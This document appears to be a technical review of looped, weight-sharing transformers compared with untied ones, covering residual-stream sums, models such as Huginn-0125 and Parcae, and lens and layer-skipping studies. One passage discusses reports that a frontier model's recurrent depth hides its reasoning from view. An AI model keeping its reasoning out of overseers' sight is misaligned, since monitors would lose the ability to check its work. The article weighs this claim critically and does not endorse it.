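# Weight sharing and residual-stream access in looped and untied transformers

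## Transformers with separate layers and with repeated layers

A looped transformer is a neural network, usually a language model, that applies the same stack of layers several times before it produces an output. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and runs once. Researchers call this design untied because its layers do not share parameters.

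Most work on looped transformers aims to get more computation out of a model of fixed size. Looping is also relevant to how much of its own processing a model can use, for example when it is asked how it reached an answer. A looped transformer sends the result of one round of processing back through the parameters that produced it. This may give the model a kind of access to its own processing that an ordinary transformer lacks, depending on what passes from layer to layer.

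### Inside one layer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. For example, Huginn-0125, a looped model described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and keeps a vector of 5,280 numbers for each token in the text. Every layer adds its output to a token's vector, and every later layer takes the running sum, called the residual stream, as its input. After the last layer, an output head, essentially one large matrix, converts the vector at the latest position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

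A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. The head then takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones. A softmax function turns these products into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the average of the values under those weights. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d$ is the length of a key, then

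$$\mathrm{Attn} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with the weights on later positions set to zero. The softmax term is the attention pattern. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a head at "cabinet" might put most of its weight on "keys", which would help the model choose "are" over "is". Huginn-0125 has 55 heads in each layer, each with its own pattern, and a further matrix merges their outputs into one vector as wide as the residual stream. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it need not compute them again. It does not store the patterns.

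The feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back to the original width. The hidden values are called the MLP activations. Huginn-0125 expands each vector from 5,280 numbers to 17,920.

Written out, a common form of the layer takes the residual stream $h$ and returns $h'$ in two steps:

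$$a = h + \mathrm{Attn}(n(h))$$
$$h' = a + \mathrm{MLP}(n(a))$$

Here $n$ is a normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size so that the next operation's inputs stay in a steady range. The plus signs are the residual additions. If attention and the MLP both returned zero, the layer would output $h$ unchanged.

Models differ in where they normalise. The equations above show the pre-norm arrangement, which does not normalise the running sum. Huginn-0125 also normalises the sum after each addition, so every layer rescales what earlier layers have written. Geiping and colleagues found that small models trained almost equally well under most arrangements, but that Huginn-0125 needed this one to train at scale.

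### Stacking layers and repeating them

Let $F_l$ stand for everything layer number $l$ does. An untied transformer is then a chain

$$h_{l+1} = F_l(h_l)$$

in which the subscript on $F$ marks a separate set of parameters at every step. In a looped transformer the subscript disappears:

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, e)$$

Now $F$ is a whole stack of layers, $t$ counts passes through it, and $e$ is a representation of the input text that some designs supply again on every pass. A forward computation applies $F$ for $T$ passes and sends the final state onward.

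Many recent designs loop only the middle of the network. A few ordinary layers, called the prelude, turn the tokens into $e$. The shared core then runs repeatedly, and a few more ordinary layers, called the coda, prepare the final state for the output head. Geiping and colleagues based this layout on studies of untied models, which had found that the first and last layers are distinctive while the middle ones are largely interchangeable.

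Feeding $e$ into the core on every pass is called input injection. Geiping and colleagues justify it by comparison with gradient descent, which improves a guess in small repeated steps. Each step uses the data as well as the current guess, and if the data were used only at the start, the result would depend on the starting point. Huginn-0125 needs input injection because its core starts from random noise and $e$ is its only source of information about the text. The model concatenates $h_t$ and $e$, then applies a learned matrix that returns the pair to the normal width, which is equivalent to computing $W_1h_t + W_2e$. Simply adding $e$ to $h_t$ worked equally well in smaller models.

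A core of 4 layers that runs 8 times, with no prelude or coda, has an unrolled depth of 4 × 8 = 32 layer applications but stores the parameters of only 4 layers. An untied transformer of the same depth and width would store eight times as many layer parameters and do about the same amount of arithmetic. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports on 4-layer stacks that run 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 times, with unrolled depths from 4 to 48. Looping does not shrink the key-value cache in the same way. The state that enters a layer differs from pass to pass, and so do the keys and values computed from it, so the 32 applications ordinarily need 32 sets of cache entries.

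By this count, a looped model has two natural untied counterparts, one with 4 layers and the same size, the other with 32 layers and the same depth. In their survey *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) warn that results from comparisons with one counterpart may not hold for the other. They also distinguish strict sharing, in which every pass uses identical parameters, from relaxed sharing, in which each pass adds its own small correction. Running two layers in the order A, B, A, B generally gives a different result from running them as A, A, B, B, even though each layer acts twice. The models below use strict sharing and repeat the whole core in order.

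### Four looped models

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of four looped models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. Much of the evidence about what happens inside such networks comes from these four models.

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, from scratch on 800 billion tokens. They drew the number of passes at random during training, with an average of 32, so that the finished model would work at many depths. To save memory, they backpropagated through at most the last eight passes.

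Ouro repeats its entire stack of layers, with no prelude, coda or input injection. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens. They began with eight passes but reduced the number to four after sudden jumps in the training loss. They trained the model to predict the next token after every pass, weighting each pass's loss by a learned exit gate that estimates where the model could stop. The state at the end of each pass therefore has to suit the output head, whereas Huginn-0125's training requires this only of the final state.

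Retrofitted Llama was made from an untied model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the model's early layers as the prelude and later ones as the core and coda, dropped the layers in between, and continued training with the core in a loop. They argue that this conversion is possible because all layers of a transformer write into the same residual stream and so work in a shared space, which lets a block accept its own output as input. The extent to which an untied model's layers share that space has to be measured.

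In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) introduce a family of models designed for stable looping. They trace the instability of earlier designs to the way the old state and the injected input combine at the start of a pass. Their models multiply each component of the old state by a learned factor between zero and one, then add a linear map of the input. The 770-million-parameter model has six layers each in its prelude, core and coda, and the looping machinery adds only 0.42% to the parameter count of the untied model used for comparison.

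| Model | Layers in prelude, core, coda | Passes in training | Unrolled depth | Normalisation | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 on average | 132 | Before attention and MLP, on the sum after each, and after every pass | State and input side by side, then a learned matrix |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 (8 at first) | 96 | Before and after attention and MLP, and after every pass | None |
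| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 on average | 200 | Before attention and MLP | State and input side by side, then a learned matrix |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 on average | 60 | Before attention and MLP | Scaled state plus a linear map of the input |

The unrolled depths assume the average number of passes, except for Ouro's, which assumes four. Huginn-0125's depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Ouro's normalisation "after" attention and the MLP is applied to their outputs before they are added to the residual stream, whereas Huginn-0125's is applied to the sum. The four models also differ in size, training data and training objective, so comparing two of them seldom isolates one cause.

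### From Universal Transformers to current models

The idea of letting a network determine how long it computes predates transformer language models. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) traces the idea to Alex Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (2016), in which a recurrent network learns how many internal steps to take before producing an output.

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani et al., 2018) brought layer repetition to the transformer by applying a single shared layer over and over, revising the vectors at all positions in parallel. At each step, the model adds a signal that encodes the position in the text and the step number. In one version, a halting mechanism can stop revision at different steps for different positions. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories, the average error after joint training on the larger dataset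 was 22.1% for a standard transformer and 0.47% for the Universal Transformer. The gap somewhat overstates the value of repetition, since the standard model overfitted at every size tested. With halting, the model averaged 2.3 steps for questions that depend on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three.

Some later designs omit the step signal. Geiping and colleagues tried giving the core the number of the current pass, but found that the resulting models could not extrapolate. Huginn-0125's core therefore receives no pass number, and any difference in its behaviour between passes must come from the state.

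*ALBERT* (2019) shared parameters to make a pretrained text encoder smaller. In the same year, Shaojie Bai and colleagues introduced deep equilibrium models, which skip the repeated passes and solve directly for a fixed point, a state that a further pass would leave unchanged. Their view of repetition conflicted with the *ALBERT* experiments, in which the states oscillated instead of settling.

According to Zhu and colleagues, interest in shared parameters fell as models grew, then returned as researchers sought to save memory and let models do more computation before producing each token. The four models in the table are part of this revival.

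### Looped models in use

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight language model released in July 2026, runs a stack of 22 layers twice, for an unrolled depth of 44. Its developers trained it from scratch on 28 trillion tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, called it the first notable open-weight model to use looping, as far as he knew. In a September 2026 article, he cites the developers' technical report as finding that a third pass brought too little improvement to justify the extra computation, and that the model did worse when both passes shared one key-value cache. The released version keeps a separate cache for each pass.

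The most prominent reported case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, about two days before the model's release, the news outlet The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth and that the technique obscures some or all of its reasoning. Raschka found no official confirmation that Astra is looped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to what he described as confused reporting by saying that the depth of the computation graph of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits unrolled depth but doesn't establish whether layers share weights, since the statement is consistent with either a stack that runs twice or a larger number of separate layers. Raschka infers that looping is highly likely from the report, the promise of published research and Pachocki's remark.

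The claim that looping obscures reasoning is weaker. Looping adds computation in the hidden states before each token, as extra untied layers would, and a looped model can still write out its intermediate steps. If the added computation lets it solve a problem in fewer written steps, less of the work appears as text, though Raschka notes that the same can happen with a larger ordinary model.

### Which states can reach a report

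Suppose a user asks a model how it just added 36 and 59. The output head produces each token of the answer at one position, so an intermediate value from the addition can influence that token only if some path leads from the value to the head. There are three kinds of path. The first runs up the residual stream at a single position, from lower layers to higher ones. The second runs through the key-value cache, from a given layer at an earlier token to the same layer at a later token, and then upward. The third runs through the text, because the model takes each token it generates as input. A state that the top layers compute for an early token can therefore reach the bottom layers at a later token only through the text.

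A model's report can draw on the process it describes only if there is a path from that process to the layers that produce the report, but a path is far from sufficient. A model that adds 36 and 59 could say it carried the one because its training text contains many examples of schoolbook addition, whatever its layers did with the two numbers. For the report to rest on the process, the intermediate value must reach the layers that produce the report in a form they can use, and those layers must use it.

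Repeating layers does not change the set of paths through a transformer. Unrolled, a core of 4 layers that runs 8 times has the same connections as 32 separate layers. The state after the third pass reaches the fourth and later passes but cannot reach the second. Input injection adds a connection from the prelude to every pass, but an untied transformer could have that connection too. With looping, the layers that receive a state on one pass have the same parameters as the layers that produced it on the previous pass. If looping gives a model better access to its own processing, the gain has to come from these shared parameters, and it should be measured against the access that an untied residual stream of equal depth already provides.

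## What the residual stream carries forward without weight sharing

In a pre-norm model, the residual additions of successive layers combine into a single sum. Let $u_l$ be the output of attention in layer $l$ and $m_l$ the output of its MLP, counting layers from zero. Each layer turns $h_l$ into $h_l + u_l + m_l$. Repeating this step from the embedding $h_0$ upward gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}(u_l + m_l)$$

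The input to layer $L$ is the token's embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added at that position in earlier layers. After the last layer of a 32-layer model, the stream is the sum of 65 vectors: the embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give the standard account of this sum in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it by a linear projection and writes to it by addition. Multiplying one layer's write matrix by a later layer's read matrix gives what they call virtual weights, which describe how strongly the later layer picks up the earlier one's output. If layer 3 writes along some direction and layer 20 projects onto that direction, layer 20 receives the write without the 16 layers between them having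 to relay it. They leave out normalisation on the grounds that most of it can be folded into neighbouring weights.

Trained models do use such channels. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that layers in two language models write features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read. One of these subspaces, in GPT-2, has only three dimensions.

### What a layer cannot recover from the sum

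The sum carries no labels. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the same token occurs in two texts. Its embedding is the same in both, but attention draws on different earlier tokens, so the first two layers write different things:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Layer 0 writes | (2, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Layer 1 writes | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Layer 2 receives | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |

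Layer 2 cannot recover from this vector which history produced it, whatever parameters the layer has. Its output can differ between the texts only through attention to other positions, where the states may differ.

Layers can avoid this ambiguity by writing in different directions. If layer 0 wrote only to the first coordinate and layer 1 only to the second, the sum and the embedding together would determine both writes. Training can keep information separate in this way as long as there are enough directions. A single attention head works in only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands, so two heads can easily write in separate directions, but the stream has too few dimensions to separate the output of all the layers. An MLP typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that a layer halfway up a 50-layer model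 therefore has 100 times as many hidden units below it as there are dimensions to carry their output. Features then have to share directions, and a layer that reads one feature also picks up traces of others.

A later layer can also cancel an earlier write by adding its negative. If layer 2 in the example writes (0, −2), the state becomes (3, 0), and layer 3 reads zero in the second coordinate. Keys and values computed before the deletion stay in the cache for later tokens, but the higher layers at this position no longer have the information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in trained models, including MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. They suggest that these neurons free up space in the stream.

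Normalisation removes the vector's length from what a layer reads. RMSNorm, a common version, divides a vector by its root mean square, so (3, 2) and (6, 4) both become roughly (1.18, 0.78) before any learned scaling. The length still matters indirectly, because a write of a given size turns a longer vector less. Adding (1, 0) turns (3, 2) by about 7 degrees but (30, 20) by less than 1 degree.

Finally, the sum at layer $L$ stops at layer $L-1$, so it holds nothing from the layers above.

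### Streams that are not plain sums

Huginn-0125 normalises the stream after every addition, which breaks the simple sum. Let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the first two outputs added to the stream, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ the numbers by which normalisation divides each result. Leaving out learned scaling, the state after two additions is

$$\frac{h_0 + w_0}{r_0r_1} + \frac{w_1}{r_1}$$

Early writes remain in the residual stream, but their coefficients depend on everything written since. Within a pass, Ouro's stream is a plain sum of normalised outputs, but the normalisation at the end of the pass rescales it.

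Retrofitted Llama and Parcae keep a plain sum within each pass, but their input injection alters the old state at the start of each pass. In Parcae, a component with a learned factor of 0.9 would retain 43% of its original size after eight passes unless the layers renewed it. So none of the four models carries a plain sum from one pass to the next. An untied pre-norm transformer preserves its early writes more directly, although a looped model can learn to preserve or rewrite information as needed.

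### A looped transformer as a special case

Every looped transformer has an exact untied equivalent. A core $F$ that runs $T$ times can be replaced with $T$ separate copies, a substitution that *Truncate or Not?* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare the two designs. If every copy has the parameters of $F$, the two networks produce the same output. They start from the same state, and if their states agree after $t$ passes, they also agree after $t+1$, because both networks apply the same function to the same input.

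The argument also holds for models with a key-value cache. In the design defined in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), each pass has its own cache and never reads another pass's, just as each layer of an untied model has its own. An untied equivalent must also copy any additional inputs. For example, the looped models in *Inside the Loop* (2026) add a different vector to the state at the start of each pass, and their untied equivalents would need the same vectors at the same points.

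At a fixed depth and width, looping therefore adds no path and no function that an untied transformer could not express, but an untied transformer can express some functions that a looped one cannot. For example, in a stream with one dimension, two untied layers can turn $h$ into $-h$ if the first flips the sign of its input and the second leaves it alone. No continuous function on the number line does this when applied twice, because it would have to be always increasing or always decreasing, and applying either kind twice gives an increasing function. In two dimensions, a looped layer can turn $h$ into $-h$ by rotating it a quarter turn each time. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* shows, much more generally, that a slightly larger looped model can simulate an untied model with few distinct layers.

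There is some evidence that intermediate states affect the output of trained looped models much as they do in ordinary deep ones. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) estimates how a small change to the state at each point alters the output. By this measure, the effect depends on where a layer application falls in the unrolled network, and the looped model is indistinguishable from a generic 192-layer network.

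Any looped network can be written as an untied network of the same depth and width whose weights happen to repeat. So if a looped model has better access to its own processing, the advantage must come from the solutions that training finds, the smaller number of parameters, or the freedom to run more passes.

### What the argument leaves open

An untied network could hold identical copies of a layer, but ordinary training does little to produce them. Even if the copies started out equal, each would receive its own gradient and they would drift apart. *DeepLoop* (2026) explains that in a looped model, the gradient for a shared parameter is a sum over all passes. If the contributions point the same way, a model with $R$ passes makes an update up to $R$ times larger, and that update changes every pass. This can push training towards an operation that is useful at many depths, or make training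 unstable. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) cites looped models that drift, run past a good answer or collapse into shallow computation when their design does not suit repetition.

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) tests how weight sharing affects what a model learns. Its models all have an unrolled depth of 12 but use between 1 and 12 separate sets of weights. When the models had equal width, and those with more sets therefore had more parameters, untying seemed to help slightly. But when the less-tied models were narrowed to keep the parameter count fixed, the fully untied model was the worst at handling inputs longer than those in training. On a harder task based on $A_5$, the group of even permutations of five objects, every model with three or more sets failed in all nine runs, while more heavily tied models learned it. This is consistent with the inclusion argument, which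 compares networks of equal width, because a narrower untied network need not contain the looped one.

Training can also affect when information becomes readable. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) compares small looped and untied models with unrolled depths of 44 and 88 layers. It fits a readout to the state at each measured depth and scores it by how many bits of information about memorised facts it recovers. Looped models given the two larger sets of facts reached half their final score after 40% to 65% of their depth. Untied models of the same width needed 81% to 88%, although they ended with the same score. When a fact becomes readable only near the top, few layers remain to use it. Each configuration was run only once, and the looped models were sampled only between passes, so the existence of the gap is more certain than its exact size.

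The second open matter is the resources an untied model needs. In *Inside the Loop*, a 4-layer core that runs eight times has 3.22 million parameters, while an untied 32-layer model has 25.72 million. Each untied copy of the core also has to learn separately.

The argument also assumes a fixed number of passes, but a looped model can run more. Le and colleagues describe a construction that decides whether two points in a network of $n$ points are connected. It marks all pairs of points joined by a path up to some maximum length, and each further pass combines these paths in pairs, which doubles that length. Ten passes are enough for about 1,000 points and twenty for about a million, with the same parameters throughout. An untied copy with only enough layers for ten passes could not run the other ten. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) formalises the general point that if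 the number of passes grows with the length of the input, so does the depth of the circuit that the model can represent.

These results concern hand-constructed parameters, and the connectivity construction also needs $n^3$ extra tokens as workspace. Trained models offer more limited support. Le and colleagues cite an experiment by Kohli and colleagues in which a 4-layer core, trained with eight passes on problems of up to 12 reasoning steps, solved some longer problems when given additional passes. Huginn-0125's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense text completion, rises from 58.5% with 8 passes to 65.2% with 32. This shows that the model benefits from depth, but its training already covered that range, so the result doesn't test depths beyond those used in training.

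### How far later layers use earlier writes

The residual sum lets any layer read any earlier write that later writes have not cancelled. It is hard to measure how much trained models use this access, because addition makes neighbouring states similar whatever the layers do. For example, the inputs to layers 20 and 21 differ by only two terms of the sum.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measure how much the states at a model's $L$ layers differ, on a scale from 1 (all equivalent) to $L$ (all unrelated). Even if every layer wrote an update unrelated to all the others, the accumulated states would score only $2L/(L+1)$, or 1.94 for a 32-layer model. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured scored 20% to 44% below this reference, largely because real layers' updates are correlated. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding that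 the models waste most of their layers. Similar states may still contain small differences that matter a great deal to a later layer.

Interventions test this more directly. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school mathematics problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured the change in what each later layer wrote. Later layers' outputs changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network and little when it was in the second, but the final prediction changed about as much in both cases. The upper layers seem to adjust the next-token prediction separately and build little on one another's outputs.

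How layers update the state also changes at about the same depth. In much of the first half, layers write against the existing direction of the stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. Layers in the second half tend to strengthen what is there. The logit lens, which applies the model's output head to an intermediate state, also begins to give predictions close to the final ones around this point. The erasure interpretation is tentative because features may overlap and a layer can add a new feature while removing an old one.

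A second experiment skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. This time, skipping layers in the upper half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. This result matters more than the first for a model that is asked about its processing after it has answered. The cache gives later tokens access to what the upper layers computed earlier, but the model made little use of it in these problems. Because the text was fixed in advance, the experiment did not measure how the upper layers affect later processing by choosing the tokens the model reads next.

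Some later layers draw directly on distant earlier ones. When Csordás and colleagues subtracted a layer's contribution from the inputs of later layers, without letting the change spread, they found strong direct effects between scattered pairs of layers, some of them far apart. Virtual weights describe this kind of long-range reading.

They then asked whether harder problems use more depth. Let $e_l$ be the effect of layer $l$ on computation at later tokens. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by that effect:

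$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score did not rise with the number of steps in a problem, though it should have if models solved later steps in higher layers. This held for questions that chain several facts together and for mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found no systematic change with difficulty.

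Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that these tests were too coarse to detect a difference, because they averaged over many answer tokens and used broad grades of difficulty. They wrote short family stories in which the model must combine 2 to 10 relationships and answer with a single word, such as "grandson". They tested models of about 120 million to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories of each length. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens showed the answers to shorter stories several layers earlier than the answers to longer ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference.

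They also used activation patching to trace how information moved between tokens. They changed one relationship in a story, ran the model on the altered version, and restored the original state at a single layer and position to see whether the original answer returned. In longer stories, information about the changed word generally began to spread to other tokens at lower layers, which left more layers to combine it. Pretrained models therefore show some adaptation to difficulty, but the evidence is limited and varies with model size and method.

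An answer can be present in the residual stream and still not reach the output. On the 10-relationship stories, the logit lens decoded the right answer in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, but in only 10% at the final layer. There, the model often predicted a blank line of underscores instead. Curth and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format partly caused this.

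When Curth and colleagues trained all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, the models' use of depth became clearer. Correct answers to harder stories appeared at higher layers, and the models used more of their layers to move information between tokens. These models also lost their general language ability and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relationships. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned to spread ten steps over its whole depth may have no layers left for an eleventh. When they updated only the attention weights, the models handled the longer stories, but the depth at which their answers became readable hardly changed with difficulty.

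It remains uncertain whether layer sharing encourages better use of depth. Csordás and colleagues compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a looped design, both with 244 million parameters and trained on mathematics problems. MoEUT used more of its depth in the four examples they examined. When training covered only the answers, MoEUT's accuracy on longer multiplication and division problems was 63%, against 48% for the standard model. When the models were also trained to predict the questions, MoEUT scored 36% and the standard model 41%.

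## Whether layers at different depths share a format

Residual addition can carry a write from layer 3 to layer 20, but layer 20 can use it only if its parameters suit how the write encodes information. Researchers often say that layers at two depths share a format, or a representation space, which can mean any of three things: one layer can process states from both depths, one probe or lens can decode states from both, or a direction in the stream, such as one that represents Italy, has the same meaning at both, so later layers respond to it in the same way.

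The core of a looped model can process the state on every pass even if the state's format changes between passes. Suppose the state is two-dimensional and the core rotates it by a quarter turn on each pass. The model starts with (1, 0) for "yes" and (−1, 0) for "no". After one pass, "yes" has become (0, 1). After two, it has become (−1, 0), the vector that stood for "no" at the start. After four, the state has returned to its starting value, and the output head reads the right answer. A probe trained on the initial state cannot distinguish "yes" from "no" after one pass and gives the wrong answer every time after two.

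Weight sharing requires the core to process its own output, because that output is its next input, but it does not require the core to keep information in the same directions from one pass to the next. The processing requirement applies only where one pass ends and the next begins. In a four-layer core, the second layer always receives the output of the first and never has to process the output of the third.

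Each layer of an untied transformer has its own weights, so training could in principle give each layer its own input format. Residual addition works against this, because what a layer writes keeps its direction unless a later layer acts on it. To change the format, a layer would have to delete the old content and write it again in a new form. For this reason, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, suspected that the middle layers of a transformer use a common space. They note that a multilayer network without residual connections has nothing to encourage a common space.

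### Running untied layers out of order

Sun and colleagues tested whether layers at different depths share a format in Llama2, an untied language model, and BERT-Large, an older text encoder. They changed the order in which the layers ran without changing Llama2's parameters. In the 32-layer version of Llama2, they skipped single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, so that layer 6, for example, received the output of layer 4. The model's word predictions held up fairly well when the change was in the middle of the network, but skipping one of the first few layers was catastrophic.

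The states showed a similar division. In the 40-layer version, their cosine similarities separated the layers into four groups: the first layer, the next three, the long middle, and the last one or two. Similarity between running sums is weak evidence of a shared format on its own. If a model still works when a layer is skipped, that is not conclusive either, because one layer contributes only a small part of the sum.

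In a harder test, Sun and colleagues rearranged many middle layers at once, running them in reverse order, in random order, or in parallel on the same input with their outputs averaged. Performance fell gradually as they included more layers, except on grade-school mathematics problems with the layers in parallel. All three arrangements did better than leaving the same layers out, so the displaced layers must have extracted something useful from states they had never received in training. Mathematical and abstract reasoning suffered more than commonsense text completion, presumably because reasoning steps have to happen in order.

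Then they replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre layer, which amounts to looping a layer in a model that was never trained for it. This was the most damaging change, much worse than skipping the layers, and it quickly brought the model down to chance. So the middle layers can read one another's states but perform different computations, and a layer that can read a state may still change it in an unhelpful way.

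A more recent experiment shows that repeating layers can help if the other layers stay in place. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-8B, an untied model with 36 layers, and ran each possible block of consecutive layers twice in a row, without retraining the model. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy on questions from six subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Unlike in the Llama2 experiment, every layer kept its place, and the repeated block contained several layers that normally run in sequence.

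Westerhoff and colleagues also found that accuracy collapsed when a repeated or skipped block included layers from both sides of layer 6. The token predictions decoded from the states changed sharply at the same layer. They found a second boundary around layer 25, beyond which skipping layers did little harm. The result comes from one model and one benchmark. Layers 18 to 22 were also the best of many blocks tried, so selection may account for some of the gain.

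Westerhoff and colleagues mainly searched for a separate sequence of skipped and repeated blocks for each question, in six models. Repeating solved more questions than skipping, and harder questions needed more repeats. The search method weakens this as evidence of a common format. It checks every candidate sequence against the correct answer, so it can succeed by shifting the model towards a particular answer option, and they found that the sequences for MMLU-Pro did overfit to the position of the answer. The successful sequences were also fragile, since undoing one change usually brought the original error back.

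Together, the two studies support the assumption that middle layers can often process states from other middle layers. Retrofitted Llama relies on this assumption, as does back-patching, which copies a later layer's state into an earlier layer.

### Decoding untied layers

A layer can sometimes process a state that the model's output head cannot decode. The logit lens applies the output head to intermediate states, but training fits that head only to the final state. If lower layers use another format, the logit lens therefore returns nonsense even when their states contain the answer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B and fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM.

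The tuned lens gives each layer its own translator, a matrix and an offset, trained so that the output head's predictions from the translated state come close to the model's final ones. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, this made predictions legible at layers where the logit lens had failed, so the information was already there in a different layout. But because each layer needs its own translator, the layers do not share a format in the sense that one decoder fits them all.

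Translators do not fully correct for differences in format between layers. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) measures how far the tuned lens's predictions are from the final ones at the very bottom of several models with untied layers. The gap is about 7 bits for Pythia-2.8B, 12 for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Qwen3-4B. Much of this is unavoidable, since a token's embedding contains no information about the preceding text. But that is true of both Qwen3 models, so the 13-bit difference between them must have another source. Qwen3-4B uses the same matrix for its embedding table and its output head, which appears to make its earliest states harder to translate. This kind of weight tying is unrelated to looping.

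The Jacobian lens avoids training a decoder. It estimates, averaged over many texts, how a small change to the state $h_v$ at one point alters the state $h_t$ at a later point:

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

Multiplying a state by this matrix gives a linear estimate of what it contributes later in the network, which the output head can then decode. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* applies the method to Qwen3.6-27B, an untied model with 64 layers. At layer 36, the token that the model goes on to produce has an average probability of 0.003 with the output head alone and 0.019 with the Jacobian lens, which is about six times higher but still low. The middle of an untied model thus has a format that the output head mostly cannot decode, although neighbouring layers can use it.

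### Two lenses on Huginn-0125

In a looped model, one might expect a single lens to work everywhere. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, found that in Huginn-0125 the answer depends on the position within the core. They ran the model with 16 passes, for an unrolled depth of 68, and decoded the state after each layer application in two ways. The logit lens normalises the state $s$ and applies the output matrix $W_U$. What they call the coda lens first sends the state through the two coda layers $C$, as the model itself does after its last pass:

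$$z_{\text{logit}} = \mathrm{norm}(s)\,W_U$$
$$z_{\text{coda}} = \mathrm{norm}(C(\mathrm{norm}(s)))\,W_U$$

The texts were 100 arithmetic questions with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) * 2. Lu and colleagues used instructions and four worked examples to get the model to answer immediately, so any intermediate steps had to happen in the hidden states. They recorded the rank, in each decoded list, of the token the model finally predicted, whether or not it was correct.

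The ranks rose and fell with every pass, in opposite directions for the two lenses. With the logit lens, the final token ranked near the top after most layers but far down the list after the fourth core layer. With the coda lens, only the fourth core layer gave good ranks. The decoded tokens also differed. From the fourth layer's state, the logit lens produced "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. From the first layer's state, the logit lens produced mostly digits, while the coda lens produced words about answering, including "answer" and "clarification".

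Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is different because its output goes to the first core layer between passes and to the coda after the last pass. Training reinforces this difference because the number of passes varied at random, so the coda had to work with the fourth layer's output at many depths but never received the output of the other three. The coda lens therefore fits the fourth layer's output on every pass and fits the other layers' outputs badly. In an untied model, neighbouring layers usually have the most similar states, but in this looped model the state after a core layer can be closer in format to the state one full pass earlier than to the state one layer earlier.

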